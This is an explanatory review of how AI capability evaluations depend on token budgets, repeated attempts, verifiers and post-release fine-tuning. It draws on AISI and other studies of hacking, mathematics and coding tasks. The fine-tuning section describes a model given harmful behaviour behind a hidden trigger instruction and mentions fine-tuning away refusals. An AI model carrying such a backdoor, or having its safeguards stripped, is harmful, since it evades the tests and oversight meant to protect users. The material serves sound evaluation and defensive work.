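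McFadyen and colleagues drew these curves for up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, they tested three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5 on five benchmarks, all in one ReAct-style scaffold. They compared the score at a budget typical of published evaluations with the score at their own budget cap. The last column of the table gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

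| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

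Larger budgets brought average gains in mathematics and expert questions, but the gains in software and medicine were very small. The average understates the benefit on Terminal-Bench, where the cap was only 1.4 times the typical budget. A gain of 1.3 points is large for such a small increase, and all six models were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times the usual one made almost no difference.

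The starting token limit matters just as much. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), which summarises the same research, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that gain comes before the upper end of the typical range, so an evaluator who already allows several million tokens would gain less from raising the limit than one who stops at 1 million.

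Results on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, with margins of ±11.0 and ±10.4 points around the averages. FrontierMath's 12 problems are also public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam depended on feedback. Models gained 15.5 points when they could resubmit and were told whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when they could resubmit without being told.

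Performance can plateau for very different reasons. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Of the five models tested on it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview levelled off before the cap of 100 million tokens. Sonnet seems to have got stuck early, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

The scaffold's stopping rule can also flatten a curve. In this study, the scaffold ended a run if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. On SWE-bench Pro, 92% of runs without feedback ended this way and only 8% used up their tokens, so a larger budget could not have changed most of them. A scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have changed some. On Terminal-Bench, 34% of runs ran out of tokens. Evaluators should therefore publish why runs ended, along with the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues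 checked 61 published sources and found that 42 gave no token limit.

### Cyber tasks and the time horizon

AISI has found some of the largest effects of increasing token budgets in cybersecurity. Working with the security company Irregular, it gave models 10 to 50 times the token budgets common in the field. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Models from November 2025 onwards gained more from the extra tokens than earlier ones did, although AISI had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

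Raising the token budget also lengthens a model's time horizon. AISI estimates time horizons at an 80% success rate for short self-contained hacking exercises. For the best current models, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, it rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The newest models gained the most, so the budget also affects how fast the field seems to be moving. Among models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If time horizons doubled every four months at the lower budget, they would double every two and a half months at the higher one. Two teams that tested the same models on the same tasks with different budgets could disagree considerably about the speed of progress. A low cap can also understate a new model's ability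 more than an old one's, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model can give misleading results for this year's.

The cyber results in the study by McFadyen and colleagues come from AISI's data, and most of those researchers work at AISI, so these results are not independent of AISI's findings. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the same steady improvement may not hold for all software tasks.

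### Longer tasks need more tokens

Part of the explanation is that bigger jobs take more work. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking exercises, found the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each one, and plotted that against the time a skilled person would need. The points roughly follow a power law:

tokens = a × (human time)ᵇ,

with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs five times as many. The individual tasks scatter widely around the line.

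AISI's very rough rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. If token use grew in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1), an hour-long task would take 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the increase from thousands to millions is usually much larger. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work.

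*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) examines the same relationship for mathematical programming puzzles and finds an exponent of 0.644 for GPT-5.4, so a puzzle that takes the fastest human solvers ten times as long needs only about 4.4 times the tokens. But the fit includes only puzzles that the model solved at least half the time. This leaves out the puzzles that would have used up any budget, so the exponent is lower than it would be on a full set. AISI's figures have the same limitation because they cover only tasks that some model solved.

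A fixed token cap cuts off runs on the longest tasks first, while short tasks still get a full attempt. The resulting failures look like a limit on the model's ability to do long tasks, even if the model was making progress when the run ended.

This also helps explain why capability curves rise so smoothly. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) looked at tasks one at a time and found that the curve for a single task is fairly steep. The model almost never succeeds below a certain budget, and then its success rate climbs over a narrow range. The threshold varies by task, so the average over many tasks rises gradually, by about the same amount for each doubling of the budget.

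This makes it possible to forecast some results with little compute. A full evaluation in their study took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. With a statistical model of the individual curves, they could tell successive generations of models apart using only 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. An evaluator can therefore use short runs to rank models, but not to show that a model can't do a particular dangerous task.

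### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A curve can rise between model generations because newer models solve new tasks, solve the same tasks more often, or solve them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens needed to solve them.

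They then estimated how each one changes with a model's release date. The table uses these estimates to show the difference between the oldest and newest models tested, for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking exercises | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
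| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| SWE-bench Pro | +3.5 | +10 | −19% |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |

Reach improved on every benchmark and reliability on all but one. Efficiency improved on four, and that pattern held among only the tasks that every model could solve. These results are averages, and AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

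It is less clear whether newer models also gain more from each additional token. McFadyen and colleagues found that, after a model's first successes, newer models had steeper curves on the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but they found little or no trend on the other three benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend in the gain per token across a broader set of results, though the largest budget models could use productively grew over time. AISI's finding that newer models benefit more from extra compute therefore seems to apply mainly to long tasks where the model can keep testing its work.

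Evaluators can use the same three measures when the weights stay frozen and only the scaffold changes. Suppose a new scaffold raises a model's score at 2 million tokens from 20% to 40%. If the old scaffold also reaches 40% with 10 million tokens, the gain is mostly efficiency, and a release test with a large enough token budget would have shown the higher score. If the old scaffold levels off at 25% however long it runs, the new one lets the model solve tasks that extra tokens alone would not, and findings from even a high-budget release test would be out of date.

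### Cost per success

Evaluators can't raise budgets indefinitely, so they need a way to decide where to stop. Irregular proposes using cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular calculated it at different budgets for their harder tasks and found that it falls and then rises as the budget grows. Very small budgets are wasted because almost every attempt fails, while at very large budgets most of the extra money goes on runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or is following a hopeless approach.

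Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at $1 per million tokens, and each failed attempt uses its whole budget. Successful attempts that finish within 2 million tokens cost $1.50 on average, and the table assumes plausible costs for those that take longer.

| Token budget | Successes out of 100 | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2 | $199 | about $100 |
| 10 million | 25 | $875 | $35 |
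| 50 million | 35 | $3,625 | about $104 |

In the example, the cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens. AISI suggests looking for this minimum because it gives a good estimate of capability without overspending. It is useful for estimating what an ordinary user would pay, but it is a poor place to stop a test of dangerous capabilities. Stopping there would miss 10 of the 35 successes. Those 10 cost $275 each, which might not deter someone planning a serious attack.

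Individual runs are often inexpensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Most of the cost of a full evaluation comes from repeating such runs across many tasks.

Token prices alone are a bad guide to cost per success. *OpenRUA* (2026) tested language models as robot controllers. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token of the models compared, but each success cost $93.30, against $18.90 for GPT-6 Astra at medium effort. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra wrote more per turn, but the average cost of an attempt fell from $11.80 to $10.00. Its success rate also rose from 62.5% to 69.0%, so each success cost about $14.50. With 200 attempts at each setting, the rise in success rate could be due to chance.

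### How much recent progress comes from inference compute

If models complete longer tasks mainly because developers spend more on each one, progress could soon become unaffordable. Training costs are spread over every use of a model, but users pay for inference each time. Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that higher spending per task explains at least part of the increase in task length.

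Ord starts from a METR chart that plots each model's 50% time horizon against the spending allowed per task. Dividing that spending by the time horizon gives an hourly cost, which he compares with about $120 for a human software engineer. Each model has a "sweet spot" where its hourly cost is lowest. Among the models on the chart, this lowest cost ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Beyond the sweet spot, the time horizon grows more slowly than spending. Ord places the saturation point where 10% more spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

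Costs were much higher near saturation. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. The longer tasks cost about 25 times as much, though they were less than three times as long. At its full time horizon of one and a half hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, more than the human. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He notes that the chart covers few models and that METR may have overestimated OpenAI's prices, which it based on those of the older o1.

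Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that a run may cost more only because the task is larger, just as a person costs eight times as much for eight hours of work as for one. It proposes using "inference scaling" only for spending more as a fraction of what a human would cost. Redwood expects a model's costs to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, after which further gains become much more expensive. A better model extends the proportional range, so it can do longer tasks for the same fraction of the human cost, and developers can repeat that kind of progress without the models becoming too expensive to use.

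Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts in its post use invented data to illustrate the argument, so they are not evidence for it. In a comment on the post, Ord replied that the real curves at first rise even faster than in proportion to cost, with some time horizons growing as the fifth power of cost or faster. He also pointed out that sweet spots can become more expensive per hour even when each new model beats the last at every budget.

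AISI's power law supports Redwood's account. With an exponent of 1 or less, the tokens needed per hour of human work stay constant or fall as tasks get longer. However, the power law is based on the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens for each task, and it excludes tokens used in failed attempts.

Ord's method probably overstates costs because it divides a spending cap by the time horizon, although many runs finish well below the cap. In AISI's cyber tests, the average run cost at most about a sixth of the $60 ceiling on the most expensive run. If METR's runs had a similar spread, the real hourly cost at saturation would be several times lower than Ord's figure. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so a task that is too expensive today may become affordable.

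The change in AISI's time horizons falls between the two accounts. A token budget 20 times as large made the time horizon about 7 times as long, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work rose from 1.25 million to about 3.6 million. Longer tasks explain most of the extra budget, but the model also needed a higher limit per hour of human work.

Redwood's explanation seems better for progress from one model to the next, and Ord's for what happens when users push a single model towards its limit. The second case is more relevant to a released model, because its proportional range stays the same unless someone improves its scaffold or fine-tunes it. Beyond that range, each further increase in task length costs more than the last.

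Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same performance. This ratio gives a rough way to express a larger token budget as a compute-equivalent gain, but only below the plateau. He found a plateau for models from every release period he examined.

### When longer runs do not help

Extra tokens help most when the model can check its work and act on the result, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. They help much less when the model lacks the necessary knowledge and can't find out that it is wrong. That may be why HealthBench scores stayed flat, although McFadyen and colleagues say their scaffold or the AI judge that graded the answers could also be responsible.

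Extra reasoning tokens add little on easy tasks. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) capped a model's reasoning at different lengths on two sets of routine mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, and found essentially the same accuracy with 256 reasoning tokens as with no limit. On the harder AIME competition problems, some runs settled on an answer, while others kept reasoning without ever reaching one, even when the limit was raised.

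More reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares long reasoning with reasoning cut off after 300 tokens, for models that answer questions about images. Long reasoning usually helped, but it made no difference or lowered the score on RealWorldQA, which has questions about everyday scenes, and often on HallusionBench, which tests whether models misread images. Both benchmarks depend more on seeing the image correctly than on reasoning about it.

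A higher effort setting may not change token use or scores much. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information into a hierarchy, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at high effort and scored 1.0 point lower, a difference well within chance. The increase in tokens is tiny compared with the budgets in AISI's tests, so the result is weak evidence about longer runs. Because a higher setting can add so few tokens, evaluators should record how many a model used rather than rely on the name of the setting.

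High token use can also be a sign of difficulty. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of circuit layout tasks, GLM-5.3 used about three times as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra (34.5 million versus 11.2 million) but had a lower average score (0.48 versus 0.75 out of 1).

Even when a long run keeps improving, it may not be the best use of the tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rates their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of having the better solution. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best also gains exactly 400 points, because the best of 100 attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating the best of a separate 10. Several agents improved faster than this at first by building on their earlier work, but their gains then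 slowed. At large budgets, continuing a run improved the solution no faster than making new attempts would have.

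## Many attempts and choosing the best answer

More attempts only help if someone can tell which one succeeded. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a user who can test each answer will probably find a correct one by running enough attempts, but a user who can't will have about nine wrong answers for every right one.

Repeated sampling means running the model several times on the same task, each time from the same starting point and with no record of earlier attempts. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The user then needs a way to choose an answer. Majority voting returns the most common final answer. Best-of-n selection uses a verifier to score n attempts and returns the one with the highest score. If a reliable test exists, the user can stop at the first attempt that passes.

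Coverage is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt is right. Delivered performance is the share on which the user ends up with a right answer. If a method only chooses among existing attempts, its delivered performance cannot exceed coverage.

### Calculating pass@k

Evaluators measure coverage as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They run the model N times on a task, count the successes c, and calculate

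pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of N. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

With 2 successes in 12 runs, pass@1 is 1 − 10/12, or 17%. For pass@5, there are 792 ways to choose five runs and 252 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 252/792, or 68%. Putting the measured success rate of 2/12 into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give 60%. Evaluators prefer the first method because the simpler formula gives estimates that are too low on average. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used the first method with 12 runs per task.

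The formula gives 0% for a task with no successes, whatever the value of k. But 12 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 22%. A model with that success rate would have a 92% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts. Twelve failures are therefore weak evidence that a user who keeps trying would fail.

Pass@k is also a poor measure where guessing works. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

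### How coverage grows

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. They found that an exponentiated power law often describes how coverage c grows with the number of attempts k:

c ≈ exp(a · kᵇ),

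where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured. It also gives 32% for 10 attempts, 50% for 100 and 65% for 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds 15 to 17 points, but the first takes 9 extra attempts and the third takes 900.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this slowdown. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. A task with a 50% success rate is almost always solved within ten attempts, but one with a 0.1% success rate still has a 37% chance of being unsolved after 1,000. If a benchmark has enough of these very hard tasks, the average failure rate across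 tasks falls only as a power law.

Evaluators can therefore forecast coverage from the spread of success rates across tasks instead of extending the curve by eye. In tests on synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with roughly a tenth of the error. The forecast depends most on the tasks with the lowest success rates, which evaluators can't distinguish from impossible tasks using only a dozen runs.

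### Why voting stops helping

In the same 2024 experiments, Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on a mathematics benchmark from 100 to 10,000. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting or a scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Voting selects the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest across many wrong answers, a vote over many attempts will almost always be right. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong, and a single attempt would be right more often.

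Majority voting often lowers the chance of a correct answer on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models 64 attempts at each question in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. Voting should do less harm with stronger models, because their most common answer is more often right. Agreement was also an unreliable sign of correctness. On the questions where one model's answers agreed most, its most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

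Stronger models have a different limit, which is that often none of their answers is right when the majority vote is wrong. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open-weight reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics problems. A vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, so choosing better among the 16 could not have fixed most of the errors. Having each model also write eight programs to solve the problem helped a little. Replacing the vote when at least six programs agreed on another answer corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Eight more rounds of ordinary reasoning rarely changed the result.

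Voting fails when attempts share the same errors, and evaluators can measure how much they do. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If six attempts are wrong and four of them agree, while the other two each give a different answer, the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning switched on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on MATH-500. It also left far fewer problems on which most attempts were wrong. The two effects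 roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Giving more weight to confident answers did not help. None of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark significantly beat a plain vote.

Different models can make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which means little because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

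Agents can also fail the same tasks. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) shows that, for pass-or-fail tasks, a vote works on every task only if fewer than half the agents fail each one. The study tested 30 coding agents based on two Claude models, which differed in the feedback they received and in random variation. On 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half the agents failed. Agents built on models from different developers might do better, but the study did not test any.

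### Verifiers and the limits they set

Most agent tasks produce a changed file or a running program instead of a short answer, so attempts can't simply be counted as votes, but a verifier can still compare them. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash read attempts two at a time. It scored each attempt on a 20-level scale for meeting the requirements, producing the right output and avoiding errors, and repeated this eight times. Each time, they averaged all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Keeping only the most probable score, the usual method, left 27% of comparisons tied. The attempt with the best record across its comparisons became the final answer.

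| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Average single attempt | Chosen attempt | Coverage | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 from GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 from each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The verifier closed well under half the gap between the single-attempt score and coverage. On SWE-bench Verified, the best of the three models scored 76.8% alone, and choosing among all three added only 1.4 points.

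A better verifier can improve the result without new attempts. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a verifier with 4 billion weights, trained on annotated failures. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the attempts it chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% when the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same pool. On SWE-bench Verified, its lead was only 2.2 points, probably because most of its training examples came from command-line tasks.

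Weaker models leave more room for such gains. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), two Qwen models made 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified problem. Picking an attempt at random solved 22.6% of the problems with one model and 39.6% with the other. A perfect verifier would have raised these rates to 51.4% and 65.6%.

Mistakes by the verifier limit what more attempts can achieve. If a model is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, then retrying until something passes gives an accuracy of

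p / [p + f(1 − p)].

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of attempts are correct, an accepted answer has a 69% chance of being correct, however many attempts the user makes. If only 1% are correct, the chance falls to 17%. The verifier is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where users most need many attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this with short programming problems. They used a benchmark's original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with a much more thorough set of tests. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation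 was free. The problems left after several failures tend to be the hard ones, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

### Submitting again within one run

A model can also submit several answers within one run and learn from the earlier ones, which it can't do when each attempt starts fresh. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run in their study of token budgets. The table shows how much success rates rose from the first submission to the highest level reached.

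| Benchmark | Average gain (points) | With correctness feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10.4 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 14.4 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 25.2 | 9.3 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro. Models achieved 90% of the gain within three or four extra submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-bench Pro, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

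Even the gains without feedback measure coverage: the researchers counted a run as a success if any submission was right, although the model had no feedback showing which one was. Scoring only the first submission removes the gain by definition. Scoring only the last submission lowers success rates on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, but not on SWE-bench Pro, where models usually kept a right answer once they had one. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

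### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed these runs to compare one attempt using the whole token budget with ten attempts using a tenth each. They counted the ten attempts as a success if any of them solved the task.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
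| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Splitting the budget into ten attempts did better on average than one long attempt on every benchmark, but on the first three it did so only near the full budget. With smaller budgets, each attempt was too short to make enough progress. Ten attempts were already ahead at about 219,000 tokens in total on Humanity's Last Exam and about 23,000 on HealthBench. Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget, and three of the six models did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt.

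The large gains on the last two benchmarks may have come partly from ten attempts using more tokens than one long attempt. Fewer than 5% of the runs on these benchmarks ran out of tokens. The rest ended earlier, either because the model kept repeating its answer or, in some runs with feedback, because it had got the answer right. A long attempt that failed therefore usually left part of its token budget unused.

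Grading errors also add up over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers, ten wrong answers have an 18% chance of including at least one that passes. McFadyen and colleagues checked the AI judge used for Humanity's Last Exam and found one false acceptance among 2,186 wrong answers, a rate that could add at most about half a point over ten attempts. The HealthBench judge was much noisier, scoring 17% of answers at least 0.2 too high on a 0-to-1 scale and about as many at least 0.2 too low. Because pass@10 requires only one score above the threshold, these errors can inflate it even if, as the researchers argue, they cancel out on average. The 28-point gain is therefore probably too high.

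### Tasks that punish a failed attempt

Whether pass@k describes a usable ability depends on what happens after a failure. Wei and colleagues divide hacking tasks by whether the attacker can restore the starting conditions. An attacker looking for a weakness in a program on their own computer can try thousands of times and knows at once when an attack works, but one guessing passwords on a live website may lock the account after a few failures. In the earlier example of 2 successes in 12 runs, the relevant figure is 68% for an attacker with five attempts, but 17% for one whose first failure alerts the defenders.

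The distinction is less sharp in practice. An attacker may be able to rehearse on a copy of the target, or may be content to break into any one of a hundred similar companies, which gives them a hundred attempts even if they get only one at each company.

Outside computing, the obstacle is more often the lack of a test. A patient can't try ten treatment plans to find out which was right, so the ten-attempt score on HealthBench is a poor guide to the advice a patient would receive. Pass@k is much more realistic for mathematics and programming, where proof checkers and software tests can pick out the correct attempt, if the tests catch most errors.

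Pass@k can also understate what a persistent user achieves, because it assumes that attempts are independent. Wei and colleagues had a model rewrite its own prompt after each failure, based on what had gone wrong. On beginners' hacking exercises, this worked better than repeating the original prompt. With less than $36 of compute, it raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, from a baseline of 58%.

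### What to record at release

The most useful record is the number of attempts and successes on each task. Anyone can use it to calculate pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts, and to see which tasks the model never solved. Besides the token limit, number of attempts and feedback that any release baseline needs, evaluators should publish:

- pass@1, for tasks where a failure can't be undone
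- pass@k at several values of k, for tasks where users can check the result and try again; Wei and colleagues recommend raising k until the score levels off
- the score of the answer actually chosen, with the voting rule or verifier that chose it
- the share of wrong answers that the verifier and the grader each accept
- whether the score counts the first, last or best submission
- the total tokens used, including failed attempts and the verifier's own reading.

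They should keep the attempts as well, so that others can test new verifiers on them. Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 60% at release, and picking one of the ten answers with the best available verifier gives 40%. A year later, a new verifier raises that to 50% on the same ten attempts. People who had no other way to check the answers have gained 10 points since release, but an attacker who could test each attempt has gained nothing, because they could already get 60% at release.

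## Fine-tuning after release

Unlike voting, verifiers and longer runs, fine-tuning can give a model knowledge and skills it lacked. It can also remove an obstacle, such as a habit of refusing certain questions, that hid an ability the model already had. Either change can raise a test score, but only the second shows that the original finding understated the model's ability.

### What outsiders can change

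Who can fine-tune a model, and how, depends on the access that its developer gives.

| Access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Train the model by any method and edit its weights directly | Almost nothing |
| Fine-tuning interface | Train the model on their own data, by the methods on offer | Inspect the data, test the result and withdraw it |
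| Ordinary use | Change prompts, scaffolds, tools and budgets | Monitor requests and update or withdraw the model |

People who hold a model's weights can modify it in many ways besides fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also lists pruning (deleting some weights), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) and merging several models into one. It concludes that developers must assess a range of possible variants, instead of a single system, before they release weights.

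A fine-tuning interface is more restrictive, but Wei argues in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that offering one still greatly increases what an attacker can try. The developer's main advantage is that it sees the training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent investigating a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 reported that all 1,000 training examples contained the same suspicious instruction. When the agent put that instruction in the prompt, the model gave harmful answers 31.33% of the time, compared with 0.67% without it. A test that left out the instruction would have missed almost all of this behaviour.

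Ordinary users can't change a closed model's weights, but they can collect its answers and train a different model on them. A closed model can therefore help improve an open one.

### Four ways to fine-tune

In supervised fine-tuning, the training data pairs each input with a good output, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make those outputs more likely. People may write the examples or collect them from existing sources.

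In distillation, a stronger model writes the training examples. This is usually cheaper than paying experts to write them, and the examples can include the stronger model's reasoning as well as its answers.

In self-training, the model produces its own training examples. It attempts a set of practice tasks, a verifier picks out the successes, and the model trains on those. The verifier's judgements are the only outside knowledge added, so the method works only if the model already solves some of the tasks.

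Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own attempts, but it collects new ones as the model changes. It makes well-rewarded attempts more likely and usually makes poor ones less likely. If every attempt fails and earns the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from, so developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning.

AI agents make similar choices. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents picked their own methods for improving small models, and all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only agents based on Claude used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage and for tasks with checkable answers.

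Any of these methods can update all the weights or only a small part of the system. LoRA, a popular technique, freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, which saves memory. Evaluators confirming that a model is unchanged should therefore check for added weights as well as compare the original file.

### What a run costs

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on 100 million tokens therefore takes about

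6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the run takes about 48,000 seconds, or 13 hours. At the rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume, the run costs $33 to $40. If the developer pre-trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, fine-tuning uses 0.001% as much compute as pre-training did. A single H100 doesn't have enough memory to update all 32 billion weights in the usual way, so a team would normally use several chips for a shorter time.

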